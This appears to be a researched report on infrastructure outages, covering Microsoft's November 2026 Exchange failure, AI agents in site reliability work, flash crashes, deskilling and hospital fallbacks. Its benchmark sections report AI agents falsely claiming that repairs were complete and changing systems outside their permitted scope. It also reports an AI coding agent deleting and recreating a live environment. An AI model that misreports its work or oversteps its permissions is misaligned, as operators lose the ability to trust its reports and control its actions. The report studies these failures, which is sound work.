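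Two further changes exposed the defect. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automated system moved traffic for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, from another gateway to the one that served Exchange Online. About 14% of that gateway's capacity was also offline. With 14% of servers missing, each remaining server carries about 16% more load. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the final report, attributes the missing capacity to maintenance, whereas the preliminary report attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying that the missing capacity would have had no effect on its own.

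Isolated servers failed in some regions after the Teams move, according to the preliminary report in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. These failures gave some warning of the general collapse, which came when North American traffic reached its daily peak. As servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to healthy ones. This normally hides such faults, but this time it triggered the same defect in the healthy servers. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista. Lamanna's earlier summary gave the same percentage without limiting it to North America.

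Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses traffic data from many broadband providers to show how quickly the failure spread. Exchange traffic collapsed in Santiago at 17:33 UTC, in Chicago at 17:34, and in most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes. London, Brazil and India had followed by 17:52. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84%.

Microsoft divides the gateway into partitions, often called bulkheads, to keep a failure in one part from reaching the others, but they did not contain this failure. Lamanna attributed this to a separate issue that he did not describe. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), written after the final report, also mentions a containment mechanism that failed. The lack of a public explanation is important because working partitions could have kept the outage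 regional.

Microsoft first announced that it was seeing "elevated load" but later reversed this diagnosis, as Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* reports. Many servers had failed automated health checks, leaving fewer to handle user traffic, which had not increased before the failure. Microsoft established this at 19:20 UTC, three hours after the failure began. The two explanations call for different repairs, since adding servers helps against a surge in demand but does little if the new servers soon stop responding too.

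Retries then made recovery harder. Infoblox measured connection attempts up to 68% above the expected level while responses were about 73% below it. The increase in attempts was smaller than the tripling in the worked example, which assumes that every client repeats every request within seconds. Mail servers outside Microsoft also kept resending undelivered messages. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna explaining that waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed returning servers, which then stopped responding again.

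Microsoft's automatic recovery could not handle a failure on this scale, and its usual rollback methods could not quickly undo a software change that was months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a correction, restart it again and return it to use. They did this to large groups of servers at once, sometimes more than half a region. The first corrected capacity was ready at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, and Exchange traffic began to recover at about 11:20.

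Teams fared better because it could fail over to other paths, as could OneDrive and SharePoint. Teams' ability to change gateways had also added traffic to the Exchange gateway 15 hours earlier. Exchange Online had no alternative route, so hospitals and other organisations that relied on it for email had to make other arrangements.

Microsoft blamed the outage on "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI" in a post on X quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). El Cronista reports that the company also ruled out the use of AI tools as a cause. Microsoft sells AI products, but its claim is consistent with the rest of the account, in which a software defect and conventional traffic management are enough to explain the outage.

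Infoblox and CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* both describe the outage as a metastable failure. Waiting traffic helped keep servers down, but the defect also remained on them until engineers removed it, so the public evidence cannot show whether the traffic alone would have sustained the outage. The EC2 failure in October 2025 is a clearer example of a metastable failure, because DynamoDB was working again at 2:25 a.m. but EC2's management software still made no progress until engineers intervened.

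## AI systems as operators of infrastructure

When the software that manages AWS's virtual servers stalled in October 2025, engineers had to search for a remedy. An AI agent could do some of this searching. A fixed rule covers only the conditions its author wrote down, such as a voltage above a certain limit. A system that learns from examples or from trial and error can also respond to faults for which nobody has written a procedure, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

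Fixed rules also go wrong in conditions their designers didn't anticipate, as in Ohio in 2003, when a relay responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit. But an engineer can read such a rule and work out in advance what the relay will do at any voltage and current, whereas nobody can read a large neural network this way. Under new conditions, according to Sharma and Pursiainen, an AI system may fail to act, fall back on rigid routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically.

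Testing makes up for only part of this. Suppose an agent handles 3,000 test faults without acting dangerously. It could still act dangerously in one case out of 1,000, because an agent with that error rate has a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing the test. If it handled 100 faults a day, it would then act dangerously about every ten days. Even this estimate holds only if real faults resemble the test faults.

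The harm an AI agent can do depends on whether it only advises, acts after a person approves, or acts alone. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend requiring human approval for restoring service after a failure, where a mistake could do serious harm. They would let AI act alone only where the risk is low or the task is too fast for people. They base these recommendations on argument, not deployment data. In Spain's April 2025 blackout, only 21 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the point of no return, so an approval step would have been too slow to help. When there is time, approval helps only if the person can judge the plan, which becomes harder as operators lose practice.

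### Where AI already operates infrastructure

In cloud computing, AI agents now do some site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists several commercial products. AWS DevOps Agent, introduced in December 2025, investigates a failure and drafts a repair plan for engineers to carry out. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can wait for a person to approve each repair or, if the customer permits it, act alone. According to its maker, Devin Oncall answers alerts first and passes them to a person when needed. These descriptions don't show how often customers let an agent change a live system without approval.

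The documented uses of AI in grid control rooms are mostly advisory. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator would test Genie, a generative AI program from OATI. Genie analyses the reports in which plant and line owners announce outages. Engineers had done this work by searching for keywords, and they still decide what to do.

Data-centre cooling is the clearest case of AI acting alone. In 2016 Google used neural networks to recommend cooling settings to its staff, and in 2018 it announced a version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, this system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use and chooses the one that would use the least energy within safety limits set by people. Conventional local controls check each instruction against those limits before carrying it out, and operators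 can take over at any time. Google reported that savings on cooling energy rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months.

### How well agents diagnose and repair faults

Researchers measure this by breaking a copy of an online service and giving an agent access to its logs or controls. In OpenRCA, an early benchmark, models must identify the causes of 335 failures from recorded data. The best model in the original 2025 study solved only 11% of them. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) also tests diagnosis from recordings. In SREGym, agents must also repair a running system. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) and *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) set harder conditions for repairs. The latest ITBench-AA result in the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, as of late November 2026.

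| Benchmark | Task | Best system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Name the causes of 59 recorded failures | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% |
| SREGym | Diagnose and repair 90 failures in running systems | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% both diagnosed and repaired |
| Incident-Arena | Repair 20 failures within an hour and without side effects | GPT-6 Astra | 64.3% repaired |
| SRE-Marathon | Handle about 60 overlapping faults in one run | Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 out of 100 points |

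These scores are not comparable, because the tasks, models and scoring all differ. In ITBench-AA, for instance, an agent scores zero on a failure if it misses any cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so an agent that names both of two real causes and adds two wrong ones gets 50%. The best score has risen from 47% in May. Longer investigations did not produce better answers. At launch, one model took an average of 83 steps per failure and scored 30%, while another took 31 steps and scored 46%.

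Agents do much worse on unfamiliar faults, where a learned system should have the greatest advantage over a written procedure. The best agent repaired 83% of the faults that Clark and colleagues took from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They also added 13 problems of new types, such as hardware errors and several faults at once. Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis and repair fell from 61% on the older faults to 28% on the new ones, and another agent's fell from 58% to 15%. When a disk produced intermittent read errors, the agents attributed the fault to the application, and none ran a disk check.

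Clark and colleagues created one of the new problems, a metastable failure, with a short timeout and up to 30 retries per request. In the simple retry model, such a service recovers on its own only when new demand drops below 1/31 of its capacity, or about 3%. No agent identified both interacting causes in any problem of this kind.

With only 13 new problems, chance plays a large part in these results. Claude Code scored 49% on them when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, which should have made the task harder. The study also has no human comparison, so the new problems may be difficult for humans too.

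AI agents can sometimes repair a failure they have misdiagnosed. The agents in SREGym repaired between 68% and 89% of failures after a correct diagnosis. They still repaired between 22% and 62% after a wrong one, because they recognised a familiar symptom or kept trying until something worked. Such repairs are useful in an emergency, but they can leave engineers with a false explanation of what happened.

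Many repairs in Incident-Arena failed because the agent stopped too early or kept making changes after a repair. Fu and colleagues count a repair as successful only if the service works under continuing traffic, the repair lasts, and the agent has changed nothing outside its permitted scope. Agents typically took their first correct action after 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records, they took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of these trials passed. In about half of the 672 that failed, the agent reported success before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often because it changed something it had already repaired.

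False reports of success are dangerous because an engineer who trusted one would stop looking for the remaining faults, much as the operators in Ohio assumed the grid was in order when no alarms sounded. In 595 trials of tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair, and in 549 of these they reported the work as complete. Giving the models more computing time for reasoning more than doubled the cost but raised the success rate by only 4.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The test is limited because AI companies led it and 13 of its 20 tasks use the same chat application.

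In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues woke each AI agent every two minutes while faults accumulated, with an average of about six faults active at once. The agents almost never repaired a fault in time, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. The highest-scoring method used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model once per round. A runbook, a set of fixed rules without any AI, came second with 33.5 points. As faults mounted, one agent went from filing about 4 incident reports per round to 36, but took little additional action. Some methods left users with worse service than if nobody had intervened.

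Tian and colleagues deliberately made the conditions harsher than a normal working hour. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, and they did not test the strongest models. One agent handled no faults completely in the full runs, but 17% in runs with only five faults. These runs also differed in other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of the workload.

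Few studies include human engineers, whose performance would be a useful standard for AI agents. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 database test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. A company that lets an agent make repairs alone therefore needs an independent check that the service has recovered. The agent's own model should not perform this check, because it could repeat the agent's mistake.

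### Outages attributed to AI tools

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in one region after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to a summary in The Standard, the Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The same report mentions at least one other outage involving AI tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* attributes the account to four people familiar with the matter.

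Amazon replied that a user error, misconfigured access controls, had caused the interruption, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same effect. It described the event as brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customers had enquired about it. According to Engadget, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

The two accounts disagree more about what to call the cause than about what happened. Either narrower permissions or a different action by Kiro would have prevented the deletion. Neither account includes how often engineers with the same permissions delete a working environment, which we would need to know to judge how much the AI added to the risk. Amazon has a commercial interest in its account because it sells Kiro, and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

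A second dispute followed in March 2026, after further outages at Amazon. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was an engineering team's error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far. The deletion is weak evidence either way, because it could have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassing fact. The phrase "assisted changes" also suggests that people installed the changes, rather than an agent operating the system itself.

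These were small or disputed cases, but AI agents did exceed their authorised scope in real systems in 2026.

### Hurried patches and the outages of November 2026

AI can also disrupt infrastructure without operating it. In the days after the Microsoft and FAA failures of 12 and 13 November 2026, several other large organisations had outages. Some experts and officials blamed a rush to install patches, which are software updates that close security flaws. By their account, AI tools now find flaws faster, so companies have to hurry to patch them before attackers can use them, and the hurried patches break systems.

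Good evidence supports the first part of this explanation. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security company Qualys cited in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026). The article also quotes the founder of another security company, who says emergency patches reach core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". Such patches may change components that everything else depends on.

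Whether patches caused these particular outages is much less clear. The table lists the explanations that the organisations or officials gave.

| Date | Service | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft Exchange Online | A defect in a fix from July, exposed by moved traffic |
| 13 November | FAA network | Installation of a network device |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
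| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Internal network of the US National Security Agency | Routine maintenance |

The entry for Chase comes from IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, and the entries for Apple and the security agency come from Outlook India. None of these explanations mentions an urgent security patch. Apple's update could have contained one, and a patch could have introduced the bug at Chase, but both possibilities are speculation.

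Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on 17 November that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before and that authorities believed this had caused the disruptions, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. The next day he told a House committee that there was so far no indication that the outages were related. These statements can both be true, because hurried patching would raise every company's risk of an outage even if the companies shared no attacker or faulty component. The head of the bank regulator that questioned Chase called its failure an isolated incident.

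In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the head of a technology company calls it "statistically improbable" that so many failures were pure coincidence and suspects a shared vendor, update or dependency, possibly AI. The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin considers a common agent very unlikely but does not rule it out.

The probability of six or more such outages in one week depends on how often they normally occur. If they happened at random and averaged one a week, the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 3%. If they averaged two a week, it would be 58%. Journalists also pay more attention to small failures in the days after a large one. The list included a United Airlines disruption that lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights.

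AI was linked more directly to disruption in October, after researchers' AI systems helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. On 21 October, organisations around the world rushed to protect themselves, and the US cybersecurity agency urged them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline, according to IBTimes UK. The response affected banks, airlines, government services and Wikipedia. At least some of this disruption was a deliberate precaution, unlike the November failures.

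Patching more slowly also carries a risk. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 (1.4%) of the about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, according to a security specialist quoted by Vicens and Anand. So most patches could probably have waited for full testing, but companies cannot be sure in advance which ones.

### When automated decision-makers interact

Programs that each follow a sensible rule can still do damage together. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs the following sequence:

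1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. At about 2:41 they began to sell them again.
3. With few other buyers left, these programs traded the contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
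4. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

The fund's program could accelerate its own selling, as a simple calculation shows. Let B be the trading volume per minute unrelated to the program, and suppose that each contract it sells leads to k trades in total, including its own sale. It then sells s = 0.09(B + ks) contracts a minute, which gives s = 0.09B/(1 − 0.09k). If k is 10, the program sells ten times as fast as it would if its own sales added nothing to the volume. If k is above about 11, its sales keep growing until something stops them. The real market was less regular than this, but the program used volume as a measure of demand even though its own sales had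 generated much of that volume.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many automated traders stopped trading when prices moved beyond their limits. Each stop protected its owner but left fewer buyers for everyone else, much as a data centre protects itself but harms its neighbours when it leaves the grid. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges and regulators later agreed to cancel these trades.

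The operator of the futures exchange disputed the report's emphasis on one seller, whose trades made up less than 9% of the volume while its program ran. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders, but how much he affected prices that afternoon remains disputed. The crash the report describes did not depend on AI, since the programs involved followed fixed instructions.

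Financial authorities now ask whether machine-learning systems would make such events more likely. The International Monetary Fund found in its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that investment funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more during the turmoil of March 2020, which could point to herd selling. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together. It added that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely.

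These warnings are mostly about the future. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Evidence that learned programs can develop joint behaviour nobody programmed comes mainly from simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in an artificial market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price, without communicating or being instructed to collude.

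In cloud computing, different companies' agents could interact in a similar way. Suppose a bank's agent detects slow payments and starts more servers. The cloud provider's agent detects an unusual surge and limits the bank's capacity. Payments slow further, so the bank's agent requests more servers. Each agent responds sensibly to what it can measure, but neither has information about the other's goal. The repair benchmarks would not reveal this problem because they test one agent system at a time.

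Grid operators cannot pause electricity the way an exchange can stop trading for five seconds with little harm. If learned controllers on a grid began to counteract one another, operators would have to keep the power flowing while they switched the controllers to simpler rules or disconnected customers.

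## What people can still do when the systems stop

People need to be able to run a grid without its usual software to switch its controllers to simpler rules or decide which customers to disconnect. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people with this ability scarce. Her paper dealt mainly with industrial plants, but researchers have since applied its argument to aircraft, medicine and AI.

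### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough to specify. Operators keep the rest, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Monitoring an automated system is hard. In experiments in the 1940s, people began to miss rare signals after about half an hour of watching a display where little happened. If a company installs a control system because it can process more information than a person, and do so faster, the operator cannot check each of its decisions.

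Taking over from a failed controller is hard, partly because manual skill fades without use. An operator who once made small, well-timed corrections begins to overshoot. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. In plants run by hand, they came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone who takes over from a failed controller may have to act at once. The automation would have handled a common fault, so this one is probably unusual and requires more skill than an ordinary day's work.

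Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training. Suppose a plant has five crews and its controls fail once a year. Each crew then takes over about once every five years. If engineers make the controls ten times as reliable, each crew takes over about once every 50 years, which is longer than a career. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant do well because they used to run it by hand, and their successors will not have that experience. She recommended regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators, although simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated.

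### What pilots keep and what they lose

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. The accident fits Bainbridge's description closely, but a single crash cannot show how common such gaps in skill are.

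In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation was flying seemed to retain these mental skills better.

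This result supports Bainbridge's claim about knowledge more than her claim about manual skill. The sample was small. All the pilots had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, so the study is weak evidence about people who never had that practice.

### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without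 AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Given the sample size, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in Norway with a different design. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted patients with at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more.

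| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian trial found no significant change in unaided performance in either group. Within the margin of error, the experienced doctors' performance could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI and may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

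A larger weakness of the Polish study is that it cannot show whether detection fell because doctors lost skill, because they were busier, or because the mix of patients changed. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the software arrived, 74% more than in the three months before, and used AI in 734 of them. Detection was below its earlier level with AI as well as without it, although randomised trials usually find that AI raises detection.

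The two studies also measured different things. In one randomised trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), AI helped most with adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors had come to depend on AI for the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would mostly not have detected it. Sánchez treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs testing, which seems right because a trial with a stronger design did not reproduce it.

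### People who learn with AI from the start

Bainbridge warned about a next generation that never learns to do the job unaided. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with a chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% lower in an exam where nobody had it. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints prepared with teachers rather than answers, largely removed the harm.

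Software developers showed a similar gap. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a developer needs when AI-written code fails. Both experiments measured short-term learning, so they do not show whether the learners caught up later.

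Trainee doctors seem to have fared better. The less experienced Norwegians did no worse after the AI was gone. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but with only six doctors, individual talent could explain the difference. The type of help may also matter. Detection software points to a spot and leaves the doctor to examine it, so a trainee gets feedback on where to look, while a chatbot can give a finished answer. That would also explain why hints did less harm than answers in Turkey, though nobody has compared the two kinds of tool directly.

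### British and Canadian hospitals in November 2026

When Microsoft's email service failed for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, NHS England told the news agency AFP that local services were using "other IT systems or paper records" (Arab News, *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*). Accounts of the harm conflict. Quinn reports in *Worldwide Microsoft outage did not put NHS patients at risk, minister claims* that the minister Ian Murray told Parliament the following Monday that the government knew of no delays in the NHS. An opposition spokeswoman replied that at least 47 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had reported difficulties.

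Other accounts contradict the minister. Breese (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*, cites the medical journal BMJ as finding that almost all trusts had email problems and that some operations, including caesareans, did not go ahead. *Microsoft* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, cites a Bloomberg report that hospitals rescheduled some operations while staff made do with phone calls and text messages. International Business Times adds that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for cancer. These reports are stronger evidence than the minister's answer, which covers only what the government had heard three days after the outage, but none gives the number of cancelled operations.

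Many hospitals kept working because their clinical systems did not need Microsoft's email. *Microsoft outage sparks chaos across NHS, police and schools* (Whittaker) quotes two large trusts: Leeds said its clinical systems and appointments were unaffected, and Guy's and St Thomas' in London said it had no email but carried out procedures as planned. Communication between organisations was harder hit. A union said staff on emergency and medical advice lines could not pass on patients' details in the normal way, and a backlog built up, though life-threatening calls seemed unaffected. *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage* (Marshall, 2026) reports that pharmacies lost the NHS email system they used to contact doctors' practices, and some prescriptions were late.

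In Canada, the hospital network Unity Health Toronto declared a Code Grey, its emergency code for a loss of infrastructure, because staff could not reliably send or receive email. According to AM800 CKLW's *Microsoft outage impacting hospitals, universities and Via Rail services*, the network said patient care was unaffected and asked people with urgent appointment questions to telephone. A large Montreal hospital, the CHUM, warned that the outage affected appointment requests and might delay some services. Declaring an emergency early can be good practice, so the number of declarations is a poor measure of harm.

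Nearly everyone fell back on the telephone, which can also fail. NHS England's *Emergency Preparedness, Resilience and Response (EPRR) Annual Report and Assurance update* lists a national outage of the 111 medical advice line in June 2025 and a failure of emergency telephony at an ambulance service a month later. Quinn notes that Britain will retire its traditional landline network by 31 January 2027. The old copper lines carried their own power, but the digital replacement needs electricity and a working internet connection at the customer's end, so this fallback will no longer be separate from computing and power.

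### Staff, forms, data and authority

Hospitals struggle more when the clinical systems themselves fail. In January 2026, a hardware fault cut hospitals in southern New Zealand off from drug-dose records, test results and patients' notes for most of a day, according to RNZ's *Public Service Association says southern hospitals experienced major IT outage* (2026). Staff used paper, and the union reported delays. Staff who know how to treat a patient still need to know when the last dose was given, so a recent local copy of the drug chart may help more than extra training.

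Another outage hit hospitals in Auckland and Northland for about 12 hours. The Otago Daily Times article *Massive IT outage at North Island hospitals blamed on govt cuts* describes a memo that told staff to use whiteboards and paper tracking forms and to be "super careful" when labelling blood tubes by hand. Laboratories telephoned their results, then sent them on paper through pneumatic tubes. The hospitals still had forms, tubes and instructions, which they have to maintain even in years when they don't use them. The health service said care had continued safely. The union blamed both outages on cuts to IT staff. The cuts could plausibly have slowed repairs, but it is unproven that they caused the outages.

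During a network outage at more than 12 hospitals of the Mass General Brigham group in Boston, a patient who was ready to leave could not move to a recovery centre because staff could not complete the electronic documents, his wife told WHDH (*Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage*, 2026). A paper form might have solved the problem if both institutions had agreed in advance to accept one. The sheriff's office in Arapahoe County, Colorado, had the authority to change its own procedure. In November it asked people to pay bail in cash, The Irish Times reports (*Microsoft outage exposes global reliance on core tech providers*, 2026), but this worked only for people who could get the cash.

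AI could leave fewer people to take over when it stops, even if none of them loses any skill. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the images by 44%. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images. If a clinic also cut its reading staff by 44% and the AI then stopped, the remaining radiologists could double-read only 56% of the images, or read them all once without a second opinion. A clinic that had kept its radiologists and given them other work could move them back to reading images.

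The same question arises with office software. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that NHS England would give 505,000 staff Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, after a trial in which it reportedly saved users 43 minutes a day, nearly a tenth of a 7.5-hour day. If hospitals use the saved time to treat more patients, losing Copilot would leave them short of staff time. If staff use it to go home on time, a day without Copilot would mean overtime. Copilot also stopped working in the November outage, but the reported harm came from lost email. The idea that losing an AI assistant could seriously harm care is therefore still an inference.

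### How a backlog grows

Work that people cannot do by hand usually waits, and it can keep a service busy long after the repair. Suppose a service receives 1,000 cases a day and can handle 300 by hand. Each day of outage leaves 700 waiting. If it can handle 1,100 a day afterwards, only 100 of these are available for the backlog, because 1,000 new cases still arrive daily. Clearing one day's backlog therefore takes seven days. In general,

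days to clear = T(D − M)/(C − D),

where T is the length of the outage in days, D the daily demand, M the number of cases that staff can handle by hand each day, and C the daily capacity after the repair.

| Handled by hand per day | Capacity after the repair | Days to clear a one-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,100 | 7 |
| 500 | 1,100 | 5 |
| 300 | 1,200 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 1,050 | 14 |
| 300 | 1,000 | Never |

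Here, processing an extra 100 cases a day after the repair helps more than processing an extra 200 by hand during a one-day outage. A service that runs at full capacity on ordinary days can't clear the backlog unless demand falls or staff work overtime.

Longer outages do disproportionate harm, because doubling the length of an outage quadruples the total waiting time. After a one-day outage, the backlog peaks at 700 cases and lasts eight days including the outage, for a total of 2,800 days of waiting across all cases. After a two-day outage, it peaks at 1,400 cases and lasts 16 days, for a total of 11,200 days of waiting. The minister had better grounds for telling Parliament that the November outage could have been more serious if it had lasted longer.

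Keeping records on paper adds work, because someone has to type them in later. If typing in a record takes half as long as handling a case, entering the 300 cases from a one-day outage takes as long as handling another 150, and recovery takes 8.5 days instead of seven.

The order of the work matters as much as the amount. If 200 of the 1,000 daily cases are urgent, staff who can identify them can do all 200 by hand and still have time for 100 others. If only the failed system can sort the cases, as with the invented hospital's AI tool for scans, staff who pick 300 cases at random will reach about 60 of the urgent ones, and the other 140 urgent cases will wait. A simple rule for sorting by hand would protect more patients than a modest increase in staff.

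### When someone withdraws an AI model on purpose

Deliberately withdrawing AI while everything else keeps working can show what users lose without it. The most closely studied case is Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 after an order from the data protection authority and restored it four weeks later. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half on the first two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also began using tools that get around such blocks.

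Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 programmers and reached a different result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. This result is more credible because the sample is larger, and it does not suggest general dependence. But few people had built their work around ChatGPT by early 2023, and those who had could often bypass the block.

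OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but brought it back for paying customers within days because many users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 after two weeks' notice, when OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The complaints showed that some people were attached to a particular model, but they are weak evidence of dependence on AI in general, since users still had a newer model from the same company.

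The Norwegian colonoscopy trial also withdrew AI on purpose and measured the result in an actual service. But the clinics knew the date in advance, kept all their doctors and lost nothing else that day. A hospital could similarly measure how quickly work slows without its scan tool by switching it off for a few announced hours, with an extra radiologist on duty.

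## Whether society could become unable to do without AI

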